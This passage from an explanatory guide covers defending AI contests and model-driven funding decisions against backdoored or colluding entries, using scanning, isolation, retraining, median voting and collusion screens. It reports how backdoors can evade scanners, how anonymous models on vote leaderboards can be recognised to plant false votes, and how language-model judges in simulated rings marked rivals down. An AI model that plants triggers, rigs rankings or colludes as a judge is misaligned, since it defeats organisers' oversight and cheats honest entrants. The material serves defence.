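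The test backdoors were much simpler than those a careful attacker might plant. Most used one fixed phrase, and none had been trained to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches, or use a trigger that varies with context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used one generation setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it did not test the full scanner, but it suggests that a thematic trigger leaves much less to find than a fixed phrase does.

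If a scanner flags an entry, the organiser may have good reason to reject it, but a clean scan is weak evidence that the entry is safe.

### Safeguards that don't require finding the trigger

The simplest safeguard is to accept only a model's answers and never run the model itself. A dormant backdoor then can't act, though the model's owner can still corrupt a few answers. The organiser must also ask for a new list of answers to use the entry on next year's applications.

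Answers-only contests depend on keeping the correct answers secret. BestPetting obtained them from outside, and competitors can sometimes infer them from the scores of repeated submissions, as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) demonstrates. The platform can also leak information. Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API* (2020) describes a fault that Kaggle believed one person had used to gain an advantage in a past contest.

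If the organiser has to run entries, it can isolate them. NIST ran each TrojAI submission in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the rest of the system, and disconnected it from the network. This prevented entries from sending out the secret test models or interfering with each other. NIST also required each team to name a contact at its institution. The main drawback was inconvenience for the teams, which had to package research code to run unsupervised and wait for each error report.

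Isolation works well against an entry built to steal files, but it doesn't help when the entry's answer is itself the harm, as when a grant-scoring model gives 100 to an application that deserves 20. It would not have stopped BestPetting either, because the stolen answers were already inside the entry.

An organiser with the weights can also retrain an entry on trusted data. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) reported that retraining stopped 94.1 per cent of triggers from working. Later methods are designed to make the model forget more thoroughly. One TrojAI team trained models on randomly labelled examples, which erased both the normal skill and the backdoor, and then taught them the normal skill again with correct labels.

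Retraining and similar repairs can damage honest entries. In a TrojAI test on street sign classifiers, removing some weights cut the backdoors' success rate to 24 per cent, but left clean models only 51 per cent accurate. A more elaborate method that corrected the models' internal signals reduced the success rate to 7 per cent and kept clean models 98 per cent accurate. Few organisers could copy this method, because its designers trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored.

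TrojAI concluded that nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely, and the organiser still has to score a retrained winner again.

### The median of nine entries

An organiser can combine several entries instead of relying on one winner, so that no single entry decides the result. Taking the *median*, the middle answer when all answers are in order, protects against a trojaned entry much better than taking the average.

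Suppose nine models score a poor grant application from 0 to 100, and the fund supports applications that score 60 or more. Eight models without a backdoor give scores of 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24. The ninth has a backdoor and gives 100. The average rises to 29.7, but the median, the fifth-highest score, is 21. If the backdoored model gives 0 instead, the median is 20. No score it gives can move the median outside the range from 20 to 21.

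More generally, if $k$ of the nine models are bad and $k$ is at most four, the median lies between the $(5-k)$th and the fifth-lowest honest scores. With four bad models and honest scores of 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24, the attackers can raise the median to at most 24. With a fifth bad model, they can set it to 100.

An owner of five entries therefore controls the result, and the fund has no protection if those entries appear to come from five people. If the organiser knows they share an owner, it can first take their median and count that as one entry. The fund then combines five answers, one from this owner and four from others.

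In May 2026, a competitor in a solar radiation contest used *How to catch a cheater?* (2026), a discussion on the contest platform Zindi, to report eight accounts created on the same day. Each had made the maximum of ten submissions, and their scores were high and very similar. The competitor suspected that one person owned them all but had not proved it. If one person did own eight of the top nine entries, taking the median of those nine would give that person complete control of the result.

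Weights don't solve this, because anyone with more than half the total weight sets the weighted median. A median can then be worse than an average. In the earlier grant example, the owner whose twelve models had 60 per cent of the weight would raise the poor application's score to 100 with a median, compared with 68 with an average.

Choosing the nine models at random helps if the owner has only a small share of the entries. When there are many entries, an owner of 10 per cent of them gets at least five of the nine places about once in 1,100 draws. For an owner of 30 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. If the fund draws nine new models for each application, that owner can submit ten applications with the trigger and have a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Using the same nine models throughout prevents the owner from trying again with a new draw, but an owner who happens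 to get a majority then controls every decision.

One bad entry can decide a close case. Suppose the eight honest scores are 48, 52, 55, 58, 62, 65, 67 and 70. The ninth model's score can put the median anywhere from 58 to 62, so it determines whether the fund pays when the threshold lies in that range. The median limits how bad a funded application can be, but a dishonest owner can still favour applications near the threshold.

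Entries built on the same public model can inherit the same trigger, so an organiser who uses the median of several models' answers should choose models with different bases as well as different owners. A median also requires answers that can be put in order, so it won't work for computer programs or essays. If the answers are limited to a few fixed options, the organiser can take a majority vote instead.

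### Cost and access

The safeguards differ in what the organiser has to see and how much work they require.

| Safeguard | What the organiser needs | Main cost | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Code and attached data | Expert time, less with AI help | Hide the backdoor in the weights |
| Scanning the model | Weights, and for some methods many labelled models | Computing time and false alarms | Use a varied or unreliable trigger |
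| Accepting answers only | The answers | A new submission for every new set of questions | Corrupt a few answers |
| Isolated execution | A copy of the entry that runs offline | Secure machines and slower debugging | Cause harm through the answer |
| Retraining | Weights and trusted data | Computing time, lost accuracy and a new test | Plant a backdoor that survives |
| Taking a median | Answers from every model, and the true owners | Running all the models | Control a majority under false names |

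Organisers who can access an entry only through an online service can still take a median, but they can't retrain the entry or isolate it. The service's owner can also replace the model after the test. For important decisions, organisers should therefore ask for a copy of the model and use exactly the version they tested.

For a small prize contest, accepting answers and reading the winner's code may be enough. A fund that lets models allocate millions can afford to isolate several models with different owners, scan each one and take the median of their allocations. Scanning so few models also keeps false alarms manageable.

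### Checks after the winner is in use

PetFinder.my discovered the cheating only when it tried to use the winning entry. DataRobot recommends continuing to measure a model's accuracy once it is in use, which catches entries that did well only on the test. But if a model predicts something six months ahead, the organiser has to wait six months to learn whether it was right. Average accuracy also won't reveal a rare trigger, as Kotowski and colleagues point out for spacecraft models.

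Comparing individual decisions works better. The fund could send every application to the winner and to a runner-up with a different owner and base model, and have a person read any application the two models score very differently. In the earlier example, scores of 100 and 20 would stand out. Running the second model roughly doubles the computing cost. The fund should also have people check a sample of the largest payments, in case both models respond to the same trigger.

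Organisers can also check for triggers by changing the input. STRIP, an existing method for images, blends each picture with others and tests whether the answer stays the same, since a strong trigger can override everything else in the picture. For a grant application, the organiser could remove one sentence at a time and score the remaining text. If the score drops from 100 to 20 without one odd sentence, a person should read the application. This check would miss a trigger spread across the whole text.

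Any automatic filter needs a low false-alarm rate because it examines every input. The early filter that Liu and colleagues tested caught 99.8 per cent of triggers but also flagged 12.2 per cent of normal inputs. At that rate, a fund with 10,000 honest applications would have to review 1,220 of them. The rate may be acceptable if the fund reviews only flagged applications that are about to receive money.

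An organiser should also keep every input and output. If someone later discovers a trigger, the organiser can search past applications for it, reverse payments where the rules allow, and use the trigger to retrain the model. Each update needs the same inspection as the original entry, because each round of retraining gives an attacker another chance to plant a backdoor. Spacecraft models, for example, need regular retraining as conditions change.

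## Looking for collusion during the competition and acting on it

The records an organiser keeps to trace a trigger can also reveal collusion while a competition is still running. Government agencies that enforce the law against cartels search bidding records for collusion using *screens*, which are statistical tests that pick out suspicious bidding. An organiser of a market or auction among models can use these screens, but one who relies on votes or on entrants' judgements needs different checks.

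### Losing bids that are too close together

Most research on screens concerns *procurement*, in which a buyer invites firms to bid for a job and the lowest bid wins. Once a ring has chosen its winner, the other members only have to bid higher. Their bids tend to bunch a little above the winner's, instead of spreading out as their real costs would.

The Swiss competition authority measures this in two ways, which it describes in the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022). The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of all the bids divided by their average, and it is small when the bids are close together. The *relative distance* is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the spread of the losing bids, and it is large when the losing bids are close to one another but further from the winning bid.

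Suppose four firms bid 92, 96, 103 and 111. The coefficient of variation is 8.3 per cent, and the gap of 4 between the two lowest bids is about half the standard deviation of the losing bids. If they instead bid 100, 105, 106 and 107, the coefficient falls to 3 per cent and the gap is five times the standard deviation of the losing bids. One such result proves little, so the Swiss authority becomes suspicious only when the pattern keeps recurring.

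It applied both measures to construction bids in the canton of St Gallen, using thresholds from earlier cartel cases. It then checked whether the suspicious tenders involved the same firms, and found a cluster in one region. A closer look suggested that these firms were taking turns to win, and nothing about the local market explained the pattern. The authority opened an investigation in 2013 and penalised the firms in 2016. Every firm the screen had identified was guilty. The investigation also exposed two members the screen had missed, because one had bid too rarely and the other had submitted no bids in the data.

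Results elsewhere are mixed. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues found that when one bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16 per cent and the standard deviation rose by more than 200 per cent. But *Ex-Post Evaluation of Mean-Variance Cartel Filters* tested screens for high, stable prices on 14 known episodes of fuel cartels in Brazil, and the screens missed most of the episodes. Uncertainty about when the cartels began and ended may explain some of the failures.

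An organiser of an AI market can't reuse the Swiss thresholds unchanged. Thirty programs built on one public model may submit similar bids because they estimate costs in the same way, and learning programs can settle on stable prices without an agreement. The organiser first needs to know how much bids vary when the same entries play with no chance to coordinate, for example after a restart and against unfamiliar opponents.

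### The same winner every time

A better screen compares bidders who were almost tied. In *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2014) studied Japanese government construction auctions, in which the buyer sets a secret maximum price. If every bid is above it, the buyer announces the lowest bid, without naming the bidder, and the same firms bid again about half an hour later. About a fifth of auctions went to a second round.

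If the two lowest bids in the first round are nearly equal, which firm bid lower is mostly luck. The runner-up should therefore beat the leader in about half of the second rounds, or slightly more, because it has learned how narrowly it lost while the leader knows only that it was ahead. Kawai and Nakabayashi found 2,160 auctions in which the two bids differed by no more than 1 per cent of the maximum price. The runner-up overtook the leader in 56 of them, or 2.6 per cent.

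The leaders might have had lower costs, so the researchers made the same comparison between the second and third firms. When those two were equally close, the third overtook the second 49 per cent of the time. Cost differences of that size therefore can't explain why the leader almost always stayed ahead. The runner-up also lost the second round by a tiny margin in hundreds of auctions and won by a tiny margin in almost none, which suggests that it knew what the leader would bid. About 90 firms that the authorities had prosecuted for collusion showed the same pattern.

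The published version, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), covers about 42,000 auctions worth about $40 billion. It identifies more than 1,000 firms whose bids are inconsistent with competition. Those firms won about 15,000 projects, or 37 per cent of the total.

An organiser can run a similar test by occasionally asking for a second round of sealed bids. The test works only if randomness in the entries or small differences in their estimates can change the order of the bids. A deterministic program that always bids 2 per cent below its rival will keep winning even without collusion.

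### Rings that know the test

Colluders change their behaviour when they learn how an organiser looks for them. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) wrote to 107 Japanese construction firms to explain a screen for collusion and show each firm that its bids had failed it. They compared these firms with 133 others that had also failed the screen but received no letter.

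In these auctions, the firm with the highest ratio of quality to price wins, and the screen checks whether narrow winners and narrow losers offered similar prices on average. After the letters, one of the screen's two tests no longer detected anything unusual in the firms that received them. The change in the other test's result was too small to distinguish from chance. But winning bids stayed at about 95 per cent of the maximum price. Losing firms bid above the maximum more often, which guaranteed that they would lose and excluded them from the screen's comparison. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms probably continued to collude and hid the evidence. Bids that can't win are a known sign of collusion, so a second screen that looks for them could catch firms that had learned to evade the first.

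A badly chosen screen can help a ring. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which firms can't keep prices high because each gains by undercutting the others. The authority then announces that it will investigate every firm if the winning bid suddenly changes. Undercutting would now cause such a change and bring penalties on all the firms, including the one that did it, so they can trust each other to keep prices high.

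Ortner and colleagues recommend "safe" tests, which a competitive firm passes almost every time, given enough data, even if its rivals are colluding. They prove that acting on such tests gives rings no significant new way to enforce their agreements. One safe test checks whether there are fewer near-tied bids than competition would produce. A ring may create this gap by telling its members to keep their bids apart, if it knows the authority looks for bunched bids. The researchers found such gaps in Japanese data.

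The Swiss authority discloses broadly how its screens work, because it thinks deterrence outweighs the risk of evasion, but it runs them discreetly so that suspects don't destroy evidence. Entrants in an AI competition can test thousands of strategies against a published threshold, but an organiser can announce that it runs screens and describe the behaviour it forbids without giving the thresholds.

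### Votes for a model the voter has recognised

On a leaderboard ranked by votes, a model's owner can recruit false voters instead of submitting extra entries. The models on Arena are anonymous, so the attacker first has to recognise the target from its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested how hard this is with 22 models.

Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90 per cent of the time, but Arena discards votes from such conversations. The researchers therefore collected 50 answers from each model to each of many ordinary prompts. For each prompt and target, they trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared. The classifiers distinguished most targets from other models more than 95 per cent of the time (guessing would be right half the time) when they used the best kinds of prompt, such as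 mathematics problems or requests in languages other than English. Even the length of an answer gave some information about which model wrote it.

An owner who wants to promote their own model has easier ways to recognise its anonymous answers. They can log everything it generates and look up each answer in the log, or plant a backdoor that makes it answer one prompt in a recognisable way. Such a backdoor can still corrupt the ranking even if it never harms a user.

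The researchers then added false votes to a simulation based on about 1.7 million real ones. The attacker voted only after spotting the target, so most conversations produced no false vote.

| Change in rank | False votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A rough calculation gives similar figures. If a model wins half its votes against equally strong opponents, adding false wins equal to 2 per cent of its votes raises its rating by about seven points, which was Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in November 2026. A model with 20,000 votes would need about 400 false wins.

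Without any defences, the attacker's main expense was about $440 to train the classifiers. Limiting each account's activity forces the attacker to open more accounts, but these may be cheap. If Arena allowed 50 conversations per account, 45,000 conversations would need 900 accounts. These would cost $234 at $0.26 per American phone verification, the price listed in the University of Cambridge's index. Discounting votes on repeated prompts would cost the attacker far more, because each prompt would need a new classifier. At about $2.20 per classifier, 45,000 conversations would cost $99,000. But discounting these votes doesn't stop an owner who can recognise the model without a classifier.

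The researchers also tried to identify false voters from their choices. They calculated how probable each user's votes would be for someone with ordinary preferences, and flagged users whose votes were less probable than 99 per cent of simulated honest records. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent. It failed against attackers who followed the public ranking in those cases, because their votes resembled those of ordinary users. To detect these attackers, the organiser can publish slightly altered ratings and look for users whose votes reflect the errors. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate, which defeats much of its purpose.

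Arena worked with the researchers and said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. It already had bot protection, limits on activity and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and further tests to tell people from bots. In September 2025, it began removing votes from users whose voting patterns were statistically anomalous. Its announcement describes these as arbitrary votes. Someone who votes sensibly except when one model appears is harder to detect. Arena also publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can look for suspicious patterns in that fraction.

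### Entrants who judge one another

Some organisers let entrants score each other's work because they can't afford enough independent judges. Machine learning conferences do this on a large scale, as most of their reviewers are also authors. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated such conferences to find when a ring of reviewers can get its own papers accepted. Each paper had four reviewers, and about 27 per cent of papers were accepted. Ring members always gave one another's papers the top score.

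The table gives the share of a ring's papers that got in only because of collusion, in a pool of 10,000 reviewers.

| How the organiser assigns reviewers | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| Grants 10% of members' bids to review allies | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| Grants 30% of members' bids to review allies | 29.2% | 71.0% |

With random assignment, a large pool protects the result because allies seldom meet. If a paper has $R$ reviewers and its author has $m$ allies in a pool of $A$ people, the chance that at least one ally reviews it is at most

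$$E=\frac{Rm}{A-1} .$$

For a ring of 20, this is 4 × 19 / 9,999, or about 0.76 per cent. One inflated score changes the decision for about 31 per cent of papers, so the success rate is about 0.24 per cent. Doubling the pool would halve that rate.

Conferences often let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, so that experts get papers in their field. Allies can then find each other however many strangers are in the pool. If the organiser grants each ally's bid with probability $\pi$, the chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at least

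$$1-(1-\pi)^m ,$$

which doesn't depend on $A$. With 19 allies and $\pi$ at 30 per cent, it is 99.9 per cent. In fact, about 87 per cent of the time at least four bids succeed, so allies fill all four places. A success rate of 71 per cent is close to the maximum, because about 27 per cent of papers would have got in anyway.

To keep the chance of an ally reviewing a paper below 10 per cent, the organiser would have to grant fewer than 0.55 per cent of such bids for a ring of 20, or 2.6 per cent for a ring of five. The organiser doesn't know who the allies are, so they would have to cap the probability of assigning any reviewer to any paper. Dropping the highest and lowest scores is easier, but it removed only 31 per cent of a ring's advantage in pools of 50.

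These are simulations with fixed rules of behaviour, and real rings may be less disciplined. But the formulas don't depend on the details of conferences, so they apply equally to models that score each other's answers. An organiser who lets entries choose what to judge, or assigns judges by similarity of subject, loses most of the protection that comes from having many entries.

Judges can also mark rivals down. When Li and colleagues replaced the simulated reviewers with language models, members of a ring marked rivals down more often than other reviewers did. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ring members did so 75 per cent of the time and other reviewers 12 per cent; with Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 30 and 13 per cent. Some of this was rational, since a place taken from an outsider may go to an ally. But DeepSeek's ring members still marked rivals down 39 per cent of the time when told to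 count only their own acceptances. Organisers who use language models as judges should therefore not tell them which entries are on their side.

How the scores are used also matters. When past scores determined how many papers an author could submit later, the simulated reviewers marked rivals down 61 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when everyone had the same limit.

Some commercial networks have entrants judge one another continuously. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a company's network whose models answer a question and then compare randomly chosen pairs of answers, never including their own. The network gives more weight to models with a good record. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it chose the right answer 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent for a majority vote among the same models. Newcomers have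 to pass tests that take computing time, meant to make false identities uneconomic, but, as Douceur showed, a rich company can pass such tests many times. If models improve their record by agreeing with the majority, the record also protects a colluding ring once the ring is the majority.

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays the suppliers of AI models, has separate participants called validators score the suppliers' work. Validators earn more when their scores agree with those of other validators, so they can earn money by copying published scores without testing anything. In response, Bittensor lets validators submit encrypted scores and reveal them later, when they are less useful to a copier. This works best if suppliers' performance changes quickly, because old scores for a stable supplier remain accurate. It does not stop validators from agreeing on their scores in advance.

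### What a flag is worth

Suppose an organiser compares every pair among 100 entries, using a test that detects 90 per cent of linked pairs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If five are linked, the test flags on average 4.5 of them and about 49 of the other 4,945, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged pairs are linked.

The false alarms also affect most of the honest entries. Each honest entry takes part in 99 comparisons, so it has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding a false alarm. An organiser who disqualified every flagged entry would remove nearly two thirds of the honest ones.

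In general, if $L$ of $N$ pairs are linked, the test detects a share $d$ of them and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{dL}{dL+f(N-L)} .$$

The next table shows how this changes with the way the organiser uses the test.

| Method | Pairs flagged | Share really linked |
|---|---|---|
| One test on all pairs | 54 | 8% |
| One test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 9.4 | 48% |
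| Two independent tests that must both flag a pair | 4.5 | 89% |
| One test on the top ten entries, with one linked pair among them | 1.3 | 67% |

The second test helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Comparing weights and then answers doesn't do this, because two honest entries built on the same public model may fail both tests. Registration times, payment details or a record of one entry losing on purpose to another are better second tests. Checking only the entries in line for a prize is also sensible, since the organiser can compare them much more thoroughly. But this misses helpers that finish at the bottom, so in a tournament the organiser should also check which opponents gave the leaders their points.

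Kawai and Nakabayashi faced the same problem before they sent their letters. They tested just over 4,000 firms, and 1,143 failed at least one of two tests. On the first test, 15 per cent of results exceeded a threshold that only 5 per cent would exceed if every firm were honest, so up to a third of those flags could have been false. They then examined a graph of each firm's bids and kept only 240. They estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of those were wrongly accused, provided their judgement by eye was at least as good as choosing the most extreme results.

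### From a flag to a decision

A flag is a reason to investigate an entry, but disqualifying it requires stronger evidence. American courts draw a similar line. Ortner and colleagues explain that since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, behaviour merely consistent with collusion, such as simultaneous price rises, has not been enough even to bring an antitrust case to a hearing. An organiser can act on weaker evidence than a court requires, but the rules should state the standard before anyone enters. The following procedure suits a contest with substantial prizes.

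1. The organiser saves the relevant logs, entries and account records, and tells nobody about the flag. Suspects who learn of it early can delete messages or agree on a story.
2. A second person looks for a different kind of evidence and for innocent explanations, such as a shared public model, a common supplier or a tutorial that both submitters followed.
3. If the suspicion survives, the organiser shows each submitter the evidence against them, separately, and gives them a fixed time to answer. An honest submitter can usually produce training logs, earlier versions and bills for computing time, and explain why the entry works as it does.
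4. The organiser holds back only the prizes that the case could affect, and pays the rest on time.
5. Somebody who did not run the investigation decides. If the evidence shows common control or an agreement, the organiser disqualifies the entries. If it shows only that one entry gained points from another, the organiser can remove those points without accusing anyone.
6. The organiser publishes the decision and the reasons, leaving out personal details and the exact thresholds, and allows one appeal.

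The hearing is worth holding because the organiser's evidence often has two plausible explanations. Google's and Writer's models, for example, agreed on nearly all their errors, and only the companies could have explained why. Publishing the reasons lets other entrants check that the organiser treats famous and unknown teams alike. Future colluders can also learn something from them about how the organiser caught earlier ones, so the thresholds should stay private.

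The Swiss case took three years, while a contest sponsor may want to announce a winner within weeks. If the organiser announces a provisional result, and the rules say it can withdraw a prize later, investigators have time to finish.

### Rewards for people who report collusion

Members of a ring know things that no screen can measure, but they seldom come forward. The Swiss authority reports that whistleblowers are rare and that firms mostly ask for leniency after an investigation has begun. Visible screening may therefore produce more confessions, because a member who expects to be caught has less to lose by confessing first.

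A reward can make that choice more attractive. Suppose five colluders plan to share a $30,000 prize equally, so each expects $6,000. If the organiser pays the first to report the ring a quarter of any prize it withholds, a member can earn $7,500 by reporting. Each also knows that the other four are tempted too. If $k$ members share equally and expect to escape detection, the reward has to exceed $1/k$ of the prize, which is half for a ring of two, so large rings are easier to break than small ones. Friends who lend their names to an owner often receive much less than an equal share, so a smaller reward can persuade them to report.

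Kawai and Nakabayashi note that in the United States, the False Claims Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf when it has been defrauded and keep part of the money recovered. Japan has no equivalent, so the competitors and employees who know most about a ring of colluding construction firms there have less reason to come forward.

Rewards also attract false or staged reports. A rival may accuse the leader to move up a place, and an owner might enter obvious clones so that a friend can report them. The organiser can discourage both by paying only for confirmed cases, only out of a prize the collusion would have won, and never to the person who ran the scheme. Staging a report then makes little sense, because clones good enough to win would earn their owner more if nobody reported them.
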